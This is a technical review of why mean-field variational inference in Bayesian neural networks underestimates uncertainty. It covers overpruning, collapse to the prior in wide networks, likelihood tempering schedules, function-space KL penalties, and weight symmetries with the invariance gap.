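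The settings differ too. Farquhar and colleagues object that Foong's networks are small, with at most four layers of 50 units in the active-learning test and only 55 labelled points, whereas people mostly use mean-field fits in large classifiers. Foong and colleagues chose small problems because a trustworthy reference exists for them. They also scaled the prior differently and did not use tempering. The 2020 evidence favours the mean-field fit for accurately labelling images like those in the training set, but it favours Foong and colleagues on error bars between measurements in problems with a few inputs, where adding layers does not dependably help.

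### What Farquhar's thesis adds

In his thesis two years later, Farquhar divides the dispute into three questions: whether the exact posterior has strong correlations between weights, whether good mean-field approximations exist, and whether the usual methods find them. His answers are more qualified than the claims in the 2020 paper.

He examined correlations in HMC samples from much larger networks, which Izmailov and colleagues had released in 2021. In an LSTM (a network for sequences) trained to classify film reviews, the covariances within most layers were close to diagonal. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100, many layers were almost diagonal, but the middle and later layers had more correlations than he had found in fully connected networks. Some of these correlations may be estimation error, because he could analyse only layers with at most 1,000 weights and had just 150 samples per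 chain for CIFAR-100. He suggests that they could also come from the convolutions, the skip connections or the network's great depth. If depth is responsible, that would count against the view that more layers make the weights more nearly independent.

He repeats Proposition 4, which concerns whether good approximations exist, along with its caveats. He writes that he has not proved or demonstrated that variational inference finds the nearly optimal ones. He also concedes that people rarely use mean-field variational inference in practice because its results are poor. He views structured methods that add little computation more favorably than before, since the low-rank covariance in SWAG adds little time or memory.

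He blames the poor results largely on optimization. In a Gaussian with $D$ independent weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, almost every draw lies about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean, in a thin shell that he calls a soap bubble. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights, so a typical draw is about 192 standard deviations from the mean and even further from other draws. The network's outputs can then differ greatly from one draw to the next, which makes the gradients noisy.

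Farquhar's remedy is the Radial distribution. It divides the random vector $\varepsilon$ for a layer by its length and multiplies it by a single Gaussian number $r$:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}\, r$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Draws now fall near the mean much more often, and he reports that this reduces gradient variance. The distribution is no longer Gaussian, and the weights in a layer are no longer independent because they share $r$.

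Gradient noise doesn't explain why Foong and colleagues' small regression fits lost their in-between uncertainty, though it is a plausible problem in large image classifiers. The regression fits used the full dataset at every step and averaged over 32 draws of the weights, and they lost this uncertainty even when they started with it. The six-weight example has no sampling noise, and the fit with the best ELBO is still far too certain.

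## Very wide networks, where the fitted posterior returns to the prior

Widening a layer adds weights, and the ELBO's KL term sums over all of them. In a wide enough network, the mean-field fit can lose its dependence on the data as well as its error bars between data points. Some hidden units stop depending on the observations first, and eventually all of them do, while the exact posterior of the same network still fits the data.

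### Hidden units that switch off

*Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) reports results for networks with one layer of 50 tanh units, fitted to six small UCI regression datasets. It compares three Gaussian families, each of which contains the one before it. The first has a learned mean for every weight and variances fixed at values chosen on held-out data, which amounts to adding constant noise to the weights. The second is the ordinary mean-field family, and the third allows any correlations within a layer. With the same prior, the optimal ELBO of a larger family is always at least as high as that of a smaller one it contains. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better.

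| Dataset | Fixed variances | Mean-field | Full covariance per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

The full-covariance fit did worst on five datasets and about as well as the others on Wine. Gradient noise may explain part of this, because Trippe and Turner could not use the noise-reduction technique they used for the other two families. The comparison of fixed with learned variances is cleaner, but the differences are small, and learning the variances clearly hurt only on Yacht.

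Trippe and Turner then examined the mean-field fit to the Boston data. Of the 50 hidden units, 39 had an output weight concentrated tightly around zero, and the distributions of the weights into those units had returned to the prior. They call this overpruning. In effect, the other 11 units made all the predictions. The ELBO improved throughout training, but the log-likelihood of the training data improved at first and then got worse, which is a sign of underfitting.

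One experiment tested whether the optimizer was at fault. The data came from a 50-unit network whose weights were drawn from the prior, so the model was exactly right. The fit started at the true weights with small variances, but many units still switched off, though fewer with 100 data points than with 5. Functions drawn from the fit consisted of a few steps, one for each surviving tanh unit. With so little data, the exact posterior is very wide for most of the output weights, but the fitted posterior was narrow around zero.

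Returning a hidden unit's incoming weights to the prior can raise the ELBO. A hidden unit in the Boston network has 14 incoming weights, counting its offset, and one output weight. To compute anything precise, the unit needs small variances on its incoming weights. A weight whose standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 nats to the KL term, so 14 of them add 25. Setting the output weight to nearly zero removes the unit from the prediction. The incoming weights then have no effect on the likelihood and can return to the prior, which leaves only a few nats of KL from the output weight.

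If a unit's output weight is zero, the exact posterior of its incoming weights, conditional on that zero, is the prior, under which the weights are independent. Switching units off therefore moves the fitted posterior to a region where a mean-field Gaussian is accurate. Hinton and van Camp conjectured this kind of move, but the fit to the data is worse in these regions.

Blundell and colleagues reported that removing 98% of the weights from a network trained on handwritten digits raised its error only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Others have presented such results as a way to compress networks. Trippe and Turner think overpruning, which they regard as a defect of variational inference, may explain why so many weights can be removed.

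### The limit of infinite width

Trippe and Turner studied networks of one size. Coker and colleagues let the width $M$ of every hidden layer go to infinity, with the prior scaled so that the exact posterior converges to that of the infinite-width Gaussian process. They proved that the best mean-field fit converges to the Gaussian process prior instead, which ignores the data. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, under these conditions:

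- the activation function is odd, meaning $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, and its slope is bounded, which is true of tanh and of linear networks;
- the noise is Gaussian with constant variance;
- the dataset stays fixed while the network widens.

A more general version allows an offset on the output and activations that are odd after subtracting a constant, such as the sigmoid. The result applies to the optimum of the ELBO, so a better training algorithm cannot avoid it.

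The proof is short for a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M} \sum_{i=1}^M v_i\, \phi(a_i(x))$$

where all weights have standard Gaussian priors. Let $K$ be the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. For Gaussians, $K$ is at least half the sum of the squared means of the weights. The vector of output-weight means therefore has length at most $\sqrt{2K}$, and so does the vector of hidden-layer means.

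Because $q$ treats the weights as independent, the average output is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[v_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(a_i)]$. If the hidden-layer means are zero, each $a_i$ is symmetric around zero, and an odd $\phi$ then averages to zero. The averages $\mathbb{E}[\phi(a_i)]$ can therefore differ from zero only as far as the hidden-layer means do. For an activation whose slope is at most 1 and $D$ inputs, this gives

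$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]| \le \frac{2K}{\sqrt M}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

A similar argument bounds the change in the variance.

The second step bounds $K$. The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, so the best $q$ must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. The prior has a KL term of zero, so $K$ can be no larger than the gain in expected log-likelihood from replacing the prior by $q$. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, that gain is at most

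$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n \left(y_n^2 + \mathbb{V}_{\text{prior}}[f(x_n)]\right)$$

and this does not grow with the width. The mean and variance of the output must therefore approach the prior's as $M$ grows. In the last step, the gain in log-likelihood over the prior goes to zero because it depends only on those means and variances, and $K$ goes to zero with it.

For a tanh network with one input, a noise variance of 0.1, and two observations, −1 at $x = -1$ and +1 at $x = 1$, the prior variance of the output is below 1, so $K$ is at most 20 nats. Coker and colleagues give a version of the bound on the mean with a smaller constant, which limits the fitted mean at these points to $18.9/\sqrt M$. This limit falls below 0.1 only when the width exceeds 35,000. The bounds are loose. In Coker and colleagues' experiment with two observations of −1 and +1, the fitted mean was within about 0.01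 of the prior mean at widths above 1,000. On small real datasets such as Concrete, the error of their tanh networks grew with width.

With more data, the collapse happens at larger widths. For $N$ observations, $L$ hidden layers and width $M$, the bounds guarantee it only if $N^{L+1}/M$ goes to zero, so with one hidden layer the width has to grow faster than $N^2$. Whether deeper networks need to be so much wider is an open question, since the dependence on depth may come from the method of proof. For classification with a logistic likelihood, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance return to their prior values. The symmetries of a network's weights also cause reversion to the prior, but the proof does not use them.

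### ReLU networks

The theorem fails for ReLU, which is not odd. Coker and colleagues show this with a $q$ that equals the prior except that every output weight has mean $1/\sqrt M$. Its KL divergence from the prior is $M \times \tfrac{1}{2M}$, or half a nat at any width. The network's mean output under $q$ is the mean output of a hidden unit under the prior, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(a(x))]$. This is zero for an odd activation, but for one layer of ReLU units it is $0.40\sqrt{1 + \lVert x\rVert^2/D}$, which is lowest at $x = 0$ and rises smoothly in every direction. Each weight's mean needs to shift only slightly because the units' average contributions all have the same sign and add up.

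If the targets lie on this curve, the best mean-field fit keeps using them however wide the network is. But every hidden unit has the same average output under the prior, so changing the means of the output weights alone can produce only multiples of one curve. Other shapes require changes to the hidden layer. Coker and colleagues trained ReLU networks with about four million units per layer. The fit modelled a dataset built from the curve, but when trained on the two observations it closely resembled the prior. On other datasets, the ReLU fits moved sometimes toward the prior and sometimes away from it as the networks widened, but the wider networks always fitted the data worse. Nobody has characterized the optimal fit for ReLU in general.

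*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) proves a collapse to the prior for networks with one hidden layer, and this result does cover ReLU as well as cross-entropy loss. The network divides the sum over units by $M$ instead of $\sqrt M$. The construction above then needs a mean of 1 for every output weight, which adds $M/2$ nats to the KL divergence from the prior. However, this scaling also shrinks the prior over functions to a single function, zero everywhere. With a fixed dataset, the exact posterior must shrink to the same function, because a bounded likelihood cannot give weight to functions whose prior probability vanishes. The collapse is therefore as much a result of the model as of the approximation. Only with the $\sqrt M$ scaling does the exact posterior continue to depend on the data while the mean-field fit returns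 to the prior.

### A linear network solved exactly

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out a case in which the optimum at every width comes from a few equations. The network has one hidden layer of $M$ units and no activation function:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^M b_m\, a_m \cdot x$$

Each of the $d$ entries of $a_m$ has prior variance $1/d$, and $b_m$ has prior variance $1/M$. The inputs are standardized so that the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ is the identity matrix. Let $R$ be the vector of least-squares coefficients and let $\alpha = n/\sigma^2$, the number of observations divided by the noise variance. As the network widens, the exact posterior approaches that of Bayesian linear regression. At an input $x$, the limiting posterior has mean $\tfrac{\alpha}{\alpha+d} R\cdot x$ and variance $\lVert x\rVert^2/(\alpha+d)$,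 while the prior variance is $\lVert x\rVert^2/d$.

A unit is active if the fit gives any of its weights a nonzero mean. Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved that the best mean-field fit has at most one active unit at any width, an extreme form of overpruning. The average prediction depends on the means only through the coefficients $w = \sum_m \mathbb{E}[b_m]\,\mathbb{E}[a_m]$. For given coefficients, the means add at least $\sqrt{dM}\,\lVert w\rVert$ nats to the KL term, and one active unit is enough to reach this minimum. The conditions that the variances satisfy at the optimum rule out more than one.

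The same comparison shows when the last unit switches off. Nonzero coefficients raise the expected log-likelihood by at most $\alpha \lVert R\rVert \lVert w\rVert$, and they cost at least $\sqrt{dM}\,\lVert w\rVert$. No unit is active once

$$M > \frac{\alpha^2 \lVert R\rVert^2}{d}$$

Their simulated dataset has 40 observations of $y = 1.4x_1 - 0.8x_2$ plus noise of variance 20, so $d = 2$ and $\alpha = 2$. The length of $R$ is 2.056, and the threshold is $4 \times 4.23 / 2 \approx 8.46$. No unit is active at a width of 9 or more.

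The threshold is a sufficient condition, and on these data the last unit switches off below it. Solving Zhang and Randrianarisoa's equations at their test input, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, gives predictive means of 0.97, 0.68, 0.46, 0.27 and 0.11 at widths 1 to 5, and zero from width 6 on. The exact posterior mean at that input is 1.026 in the wide limit. The fitted predictive variance moves back toward the prior value of 0.5 more gradually and is 0.42 at width 16. In linear regression, the variance of the mean-field fit also drifted toward the prior variance as weights were added, but the mean stayed correct.

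The threshold is this small because the data are very noisy. It grows with the square of $\alpha$, so if $R$ stayed the same, reducing the noise variance from 20 to 1 would alone raise it to about 3,400, and having 4,000 observations instead of 40 would alone raise it to about 85,000. This growth with the number of observations matches the $N^2$ in Coker and colleagues' condition for one layer. Collapse to the prior is therefore mainly a danger when a network is very wide relative to the information in its data.

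### How fast the temperature must fall

Tempering the likelihood counteracts the collapse by multiplying the KL term by a temperature $T$ below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied how $T$ should depend on the width $M$, considering all schedules of the form $T = \tau/M^c$ with positive constants $\tau$ and $c$. They found that the mean and the variance need different schedules.

The KL penalty on nonzero coefficients in the mean grows like $\sqrt M$, while the gain in fit stays bounded. Multiplying the penalty by $T = \tau/\sqrt M$ cancels this growth. The mean is then nonzero if $\tau$ is below $\tau_* = \alpha\lVert R\rVert/\sqrt d$, the square root of the width threshold.

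Reducing the output's variance adds more to the KL divergence from the prior than shifting its mean does, because all the units contribute to the variance. One way to halve the output variance is to halve the variance of all $M$ output weights, which adds about $0.1M$ nats to the KL divergence and improves the fit by only half a nat on the simulated data. Offsetting a penalty proportional to $M$ requires $T$ proportional to $1/M$. By then the penalty for shifting the mean is negligible, so the mean has moved all the way to the least-squares prediction. The table gives the limits at the test input.

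| Schedule $T = \tau/M^c$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $c < 1/2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c = 1/2$, $\tau \ge 2.908$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c = 1/2$, $\tau = 1.454$ | 1.026 | 0.5 |
| $1/2 < c < 1$ | 2.051 | 0.5 |
| $c = 1$, $\tau = 2.618$ | 2.051 | 0.25 |
| $c > 1$ | 2.051 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, no tempering | 1.026 | 0.25 |

With $c = 1/2$, one value of $\tau$ gives the exact mean, and with $c = 1$, one value gives the exact variance, but no schedule of this form gives both. The value that gives the exact mean depends on $R$, so it differs from one dataset to the next.

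They checked the limits by solving the equations numerically at widths from 16 to $2^{28}$, about 268 million. At the largest width, every result was within 0.01 of its limit except the variances for $c = 0.95$ and $c = 1.05$. For $c = 0.95$, the variance fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000, close to the exact value, then rose to 0.356 at the largest width. It should eventually reach 0.5. At the widths people use, a schedule with $c$ slightly below 1 can therefore look much more accurate than it is in the limit.

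The function that generated the data equals 1.56 at the test input, about halfway between the least-squares value of 2.051 and the exact posterior mean, so the least-squares prediction is not especially bad on this dataset. But it does not use the prior, and it is more sensitive to noise when data are scarce.

These results apply to global optima in a linear network with one hidden layer. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether gradient training reaches the optima, whether nonlinear or deeper networks behave the same way, and what happens with cold posteriors. They also suggest trying a variational family that lets each unit's input and output weights depend on each other.

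### Remedies that shrink the KL term

Before these results, several groups had proposed temperatures that fall with the size of the network. Huix and colleagues recommend scaling the KL term in proportion to the number of observations divided by the number of units. In their network, which averages over its units, this keeps the two terms of the ELBO balanced as the width grows.

This balance removes the uncertainty in the output. The output is an average over many independent units, so the randomness in the weights averages out as the width grows. The objective then becomes ordinary training of a deterministic function with a penalty on the weights' distributions. The number of observations also drops out of the limiting objective, so these distributions do not narrow as data accumulate. Huix and colleagues write that the result is not related to the usual Bayesian posterior and that people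 should be careful about using it to measure uncertainty.

They also varied the constant in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks underfitted when the constant was large and were accurate and confident when it was small. Calibration error was low at both extremes and higher in between, because confidence dropped faster than accuracy as the constant increased. A low calibration error therefore did not show that the KL term had the right weight, since the underfitted networks were both inaccurate and unconfident and so had a low error too.

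Descours, Huix and colleagues (2023), in *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network*, studied the training process with a KL term scaled by $1/M$. They proved that as the network widens, Bayes by Backprop follows the same path as an idealized algorithm that computes the averages over the weights exactly, given squared error, smooth activations with bounded derivatives and bounded data. The theorem also led them to an algorithm that needs less computation because it draws only two Gaussian vectors per step and shares them among all the units. In a toy problem, all three algorithms had nearly reached the common limit with 300 units, though the new one varied more from run to run. The theorem rules out collapse during training, but it does not show whether the limit resembles the exact posterior. Descours and colleagues leave the effect on calibration for later work.

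Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, multiply the likelihood term by $D/N$, where $D$ is the number of weights and $N$ the number of observations, which is equivalent to a temperature of $N/D$. They mainly want to choose hyperparameters such as the prior variance by gradient ascent, without a validation set. The ordinary ELBO does this badly in large networks. Their variational family is very restricted, an independent Gaussian with one variance shared by all the weights.

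They show why with regression on $D$ fixed random features, a linear model with a prior variance of 1 for each weight. The best shared variance under the ordinary ELBO is

$$\frac{D}{D + \sigma_k^2 N/\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the prior variance of the function and $\sigma_y^2$ that of the noise. With 20 observations, $\sigma_k^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_y^2 = 0.01$, this is 0.34 for 1,024 features and 0.998 for a million. With the extra factor of $D/N$ it becomes $1/(1 + \sigma_k^2/\sigma_y^2)$, about 0.01 at any size.

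For a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, emphasizing the data in the ELBO raised test accuracy from 28.6% to 87.3%. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, learning the prior variances this way took 2.2 hours, compared with 88.5 hours for a grid search that reached comparable accuracy.

The method's weakness is again its uncertainty estimates. In the random-feature example, the predictions matched the exact posterior well near the data but had too little variance far from it. In the image and text experiments, predicting with only the mean weights was about as accurate as averaging over ten draws from $q$, so the spread of $q$ contributed little to the accuracy.

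In Zhang and Randrianarisoa's linear network, the data-emphasized objective is a schedule with $c = 1$ and $\tau = n/(d+1)$. On their dataset $\tau$ is 13.3, which gives the least-squares mean and, by their formula, a limiting variance of 0.41 instead of 0.25. Using $T = 1/M$ in the same network gives 0.15. Any rule with $T$ proportional to $1/M$ stops the variance from returning to the prior, but the constant determines whether the variance is too large or too small. Neither rule chooses the constant by comparing the result with the exact posterior.

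### Moving the KL term to function space

A different remedy keeps the temperature at 1 and applies the KL penalty to the distribution over functions instead of weights. If the prior and $q$ are both distributions over weights, the function-space penalty is at most as large as the weight-space penalty, and weights that do not affect the output add nothing to the function-space penalty.

Measuring the divergence in function space would remove the collapse in the linear network. One unit with almost no variance can represent the exact mean, and shrinking the variances of the other units' output weights can give the exact variance. These two changes increase the weight-space divergence by amounts that grow like $\sqrt M$ and $M$. The function-space divergence is between two distributions over $d$ coefficients, so there is no reason for it to grow with the width. The mean-field family contains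 a good approximation at large widths, but optimizing the weight-space objective does not select it.

The new penalty is hard to compute. In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) describe the divergence between two distributions over functions as the largest divergence between their outputs over all finite sets of inputs. For a general network, the divergence has no formula even at a single input. In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore estimate it with an approximation that works for large networks, so training no longer uses the exact divergence.

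A worse problem appears when the prior is defined directly over functions, as with a Gaussian process. Being able to use such priors is one of the main attractions of working in function space, but the KL divergence can then be infinite. This happens whenever $q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the prior. For example, the outputs of the one-weight model $f(x) = wx$ always satisfy $f(2) = 2f(1)$, but a typical Gaussian process satisfies that equation with probability zero. The same thing happens in any network with a finite number of weights $P$, because its outputs at $P + 1$ inputs lie on a surface with no volume. The penalty is then infinite for every $q$, so the ELBO cannot rank them.

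*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) replaces the KL divergence with a regularized version designed to stay finite. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) instead uses the Wasserstein distance between Gaussian distributions over functions, which can be finite even when the KL divergence is not. Both changes make the optimization well defined, but the best $q$ may not be the member of the family closest to the posterior in KL divergence, though it can still be a useful distribution over functions.

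## Networks whose hidden units can be swapped

In the network $f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i \tanh(u_i \cdot x)$, $u_i$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$, including its offset, and $v_i$ is its output weight. Swapping the weights of two units only reorders the sum, so the function stays the same. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ also leaves it unchanged, because $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$. The units have $H!$ orders and $2^H$ choices of sign, so a typical setting of the weights is one of $2^H H!$ that give the same function. The usual prior, with the same zero-mean Gaussian for every weight in a layer, also gives these settings equal density, so the posterior has $2^H H!$ identical copies of each peak.

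*Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) describes a network with two hidden units and seven weights whose posterior has eight peaks, which is $2^2 \times 2!$. With 50 hidden units, the number of copies is $2^{50} \times 50!$, and its logarithm is about 183 nats (34.7 from $2^{50}$ and 148.5 from $50!$). In *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) count about $10^{254}$ copies for 128 tanh units. With several hidden layers, the counts for the layers multiply.

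### Why one copy is enough for prediction

Suppose that the posterior consists of $C$ copies too far apart to overlap, and that $q$ matches one of them exactly. Wherever $q$ has probability, the posterior density is $q/C$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log q - \log (q/C)\right] = \log C$$

The earlier example with two bumps was the case $C = 2$. For 50 tanh units the gap is 183 nats, but $q$ still makes the same predictions as the full posterior. The gap also doesn't affect the choice between two Gaussians that each stay inside one copy, because it adds the same constant to both.

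The constant does matter when someone uses the ELBO to choose a network's width. With 10 units, $\log C$ is only 22 nats, so the ELBO understates the evidence for the 50-unit network by 161 nats more than for the 10-unit network. This biases the choice toward the smaller network for a reason unrelated to the data. Adding $\log C$ back removes the bias if the copies are well separated.

### When copies overlap

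A Gaussian can spread across copies that lie close together instead of settling on one. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, starting the optimizer exactly on one of them. When the two were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fit moved to the midpoint and widened. At greater distances it stayed on one side.

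The switch happens because a wide Gaussian covering both copies has the lower divergence when the copies are close together. If they are four standard deviations apart, a Gaussian that matches one copy exactly has a divergence of 0.63 nats, while a Gaussian at the midpoint, about twice as wide as either copy, has a divergence of 0.23 nats. In the earlier example, where the copies were 20 standard deviations apart, the wide Gaussian was far worse.

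Centring a Gaussian halfway between two copies of the same network is a bad choice, because the weights there usually give a different function. Gelberg and colleagues illustrate this with the network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ and data from the function $\alpha|x|$. The best weights are $(\alpha, -\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha, \alpha)$. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. A Gaussian centred there underfits the data and overstates the uncertainty.

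It is unclear how often copies are this close in real networks. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance from any weight setting to its nearest copy becomes small, relative to the length of the weight vector, as the layer widens. Their bound is very loose, and for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs it gives no information unless the logarithm of the width exceeds about 795. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. If the layer has $H$ units and the whole weight vector has length $\lVert w\rVert$, the two units with the shortest weight vectors each have length at most $\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{H-1}$, so swapping them moves the weights by at most $2\sqrt2\,\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{H-1}$.

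But the fit depends on the distance between the original and swapped networks in posterior standard deviations, and the length of the weight vector grows with the width. If weights vary across units about as much as each weight varies under the posterior, swapping two typical units with $p$ weights each moves the network by about $2\sqrt p$ standard deviations, regardless of the layer's width. In the digit classifier, $p$ is 795 and the distance is 56, far above the threshold of five. Overlap is more plausible in networks with few inputs, or between units that have hardly moved from the prior.

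### The invariance gap

Kurle and colleagues calculate what symmetries do to the ELBO. They write a mean-field posterior $q_0$ as the prior times an independent Gaussian that stands in for the likelihood. A second posterior, $q_{\text{mix}}$, uses the same stand-in, averaged over all the changes to the weights that leave the true likelihood unchanged. For swaps and for the shifts described below, they prove that $q_0$ and $q_{\text{mix}}$ have the same expected log-likelihood. The ELBOs then differ only through the KL term:

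$$\text{ELBO}(q_{\text{mix}}) - \text{ELBO}(q_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q_{\text{mix}})$$

This difference is called the invariance gap. If the approximate likelihood is completely flat, averaging it changes nothing, so both posteriors equal the prior and the gap is zero. Maximizing the ordinary ELBO is therefore the same as maximizing the ELBO of $q_{\text{mix}}$ minus a penalty, the gap, which is zero when the fit does not depend on the data.

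To see how strong the pull is, they solve a linear model in which all the observations are at a single input:

$$y = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K w_k + \text{noise}$$

The output stays the same when the numbers added to the weights sum to zero, a continuous symmetry called translation invariance. Each weight has prior variance $K$, so the output has prior variance 1 for any number of weights. Apart from a change of units, this model is the linear regression discussed above, with many weights and one informative direction.

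In this model $q_{\text{mix}}$ can match the exact posterior. The table uses their formulas for ten observations, all equal to 1, with noise variance 0.059. The last column shows the gap for a mean-field Gaussian that gives the output its exact variance.

| Weights $K$ | Exact output variance | Output variance, best mean-field fit | Gap at that fit (nats) | Gap with the exact output variance (nats) |
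|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 8.8 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 18 | 206 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.85 | 5.9 | 2,074 |

At every network size, some mean-field Gaussian gives the right predictions, but its penalty grows in proportion to the number of weights, and a better fit to the data cannot offset it. Coker and colleagues' bound limits the KL divergence from the best fit to the prior to at most 171 nats here. With 100 weights, the gap alone exceeds that limit, so optimization produces a much wider output distribution instead.

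Under Kurle and colleagues' formula for the best mean-field fit, the predicted mean would also shrink toward zero as weights are added. This looks like an error, because the mean-field fit to a linear regression has the same mean as the true posterior.

For swapped units, by contrast, the gap stays at $\log C$ as long as all the units are in use and their copies are well separated, so small changes to the fit don't affect it. Switching units off reduces the gap, because $q$ doesn't change when two switched-off units with the same distribution are exchanged or their signs are reversed. In Trippe and Turner's fit to the Boston data, 11 of 50 tanh units were in use. If the other 39 were interchangeable, the fit had only $2^{11} \times 50!/39!$ distinct copies, and the gap was at most 49 nats instead of 183.

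This adds to the ELBO's bias toward pruning, though only modestly for each unit. Using a twelfth unit would widen the gap by at most $\log(2 \times 39)$, or 4.4 nats. Narrowing the unit's incoming weights already adds about 25 nats, with or without the symmetry. Swapping is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of overpruning.

Kurle and colleagues also look for translation invariance in networks. At a single data point, each unit's incoming weights can shift in any direction that leaves the unit's total input unchanged. The same shift generally changes the output at other data points, so the symmetry is exact only when there are more weights than the data can determine. Kurle and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure for correcting the ELBO but do not test it, and they write that they have not found an efficient version for networks.

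### Averaging over the copies, or breaking the symmetry

Gelberg and colleagues correct for permutations directly. They replace $q$ by its average over the set $G$ of all permutations of hidden units:

$$q^G(w) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} q(g^{-1} w)$$

A draw from $q^G$ is a draw from $q$ with its hidden units shuffled, so both give the same predictions, and only training changes. The expected log-likelihood is the same as before, and the ELBO increases by the difference in entropy:

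$$\text{ELBO}(q^G) = \text{ELBO}(q) + H(q^G) - H(q)$$

Here $H$ denotes entropy. The added term is the invariance gap for permutations. It is zero if permuting the units leaves $q$ unchanged and reaches its maximum, $\log |G|$, when the permuted copies of $q$ do not overlap. With this term added, the objective no longer favors a $q$ that lies between copies.

Summing over $50!$ permutations is infeasible, so Gelberg and colleagues compare $q$ with $K-1$ randomly chosen permuted copies of it. The expected value of their estimate is at most the true entropy and approaches it as $K$ grows. They tested the method on the two-weight ReLU network, where the sum can include both permutations. The table gives the symmetrized ELBO of both fits, in normalized units, and the mean squared error over ten runs with its standard deviation.

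| $\alpha$ | ELBO, mean-field | ELBO, symmetrized training | Error, mean-field | Error, symmetrized training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.009 | −0.004 | 0.11 ± 0.22 | 0.09 ± 0.19 |
| 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.012 | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.031 | −0.019 | 0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.12 ± 0.16 |

The ELBO improved every time. The average error fell too, but by much less than its standard deviation. Each fit had only 100 optimizer steps, so incomplete training may explain part of the mean-field fit's poor performance.

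On handwritten digits, with $K = 20$, test accuracy rose from 88.38% to 88.41% with five hidden units and from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30. Gelberg and colleagues take the growing gain as support for their theorem about wide networks. The larger gain is 12 images out of 10,000, and it may have little to do with symmetry. A random permutation of 30 units leaves one of them in place on average, so the sampled copies are nearly always far from $q$. The added term then stays at its ceiling of $\log K$ and has no gradient. Gelberg and colleagues report that the estimate becomes noisier in larger models and suggest sampling nearby permutations more often, which would address both the noise and the missing gradient.

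Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead changes the network by permanently fixing some of its weights. The pattern gives each hidden unit a different set of fixed connections, so no two units can be swapped. Rochussen then fits Gaussians only to the remaining weights. In the "heavy" version, the fixed weights fill a triangular block of each weight matrix. The table shows results on the UCI Energy dataset for networks with two hidden layers of 50 units.

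| Scheme | Test error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean-field | 0.115 | 0.684 |
| Heavy pattern, weights fixed at nonzero values | 0.076 | 1.027 |
| Same number of weights fixed, chosen at random | 0.096 | 0.877 |
| Light pattern, weights fixed at zero | 0.119 | 0.671 |

Rochussen attributes the improvement to the broken symmetry. But fixing the same number of weights at random gave about half the improvement, so some of the benefit comes from having fewer uncertain weights. He also writes that all six of his schemes improved on the ordinary fit, but the light pattern with zeros did slightly worse on both measures. In a one-dimensional regression, the heavy pattern produced clear in-between uncertainty, which the ordinary fit lacked. Fixing weights changes the model and its exact posterior, so better predictions don't show that the Gaussian is closer to that posterior.

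### Whether one Gaussian fits what remains

Wiese and colleagues ran many short chains on a network with three tanh units, then removed the symmetries by flipping signs and reassigning units to map every sample to a common representative. This left a single peak for one simulated dataset, which a local Gaussian approximation should be able to describe. It left three peaks for another dataset, each with a visibly different function, so a Gaussian on one peak would miss the other two. Wiese and colleagues link the three peaks to the network's small capacity. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also found several distinct sets of predictions in its networks, and concluded that symmetry is not the only source of multiple peaks.

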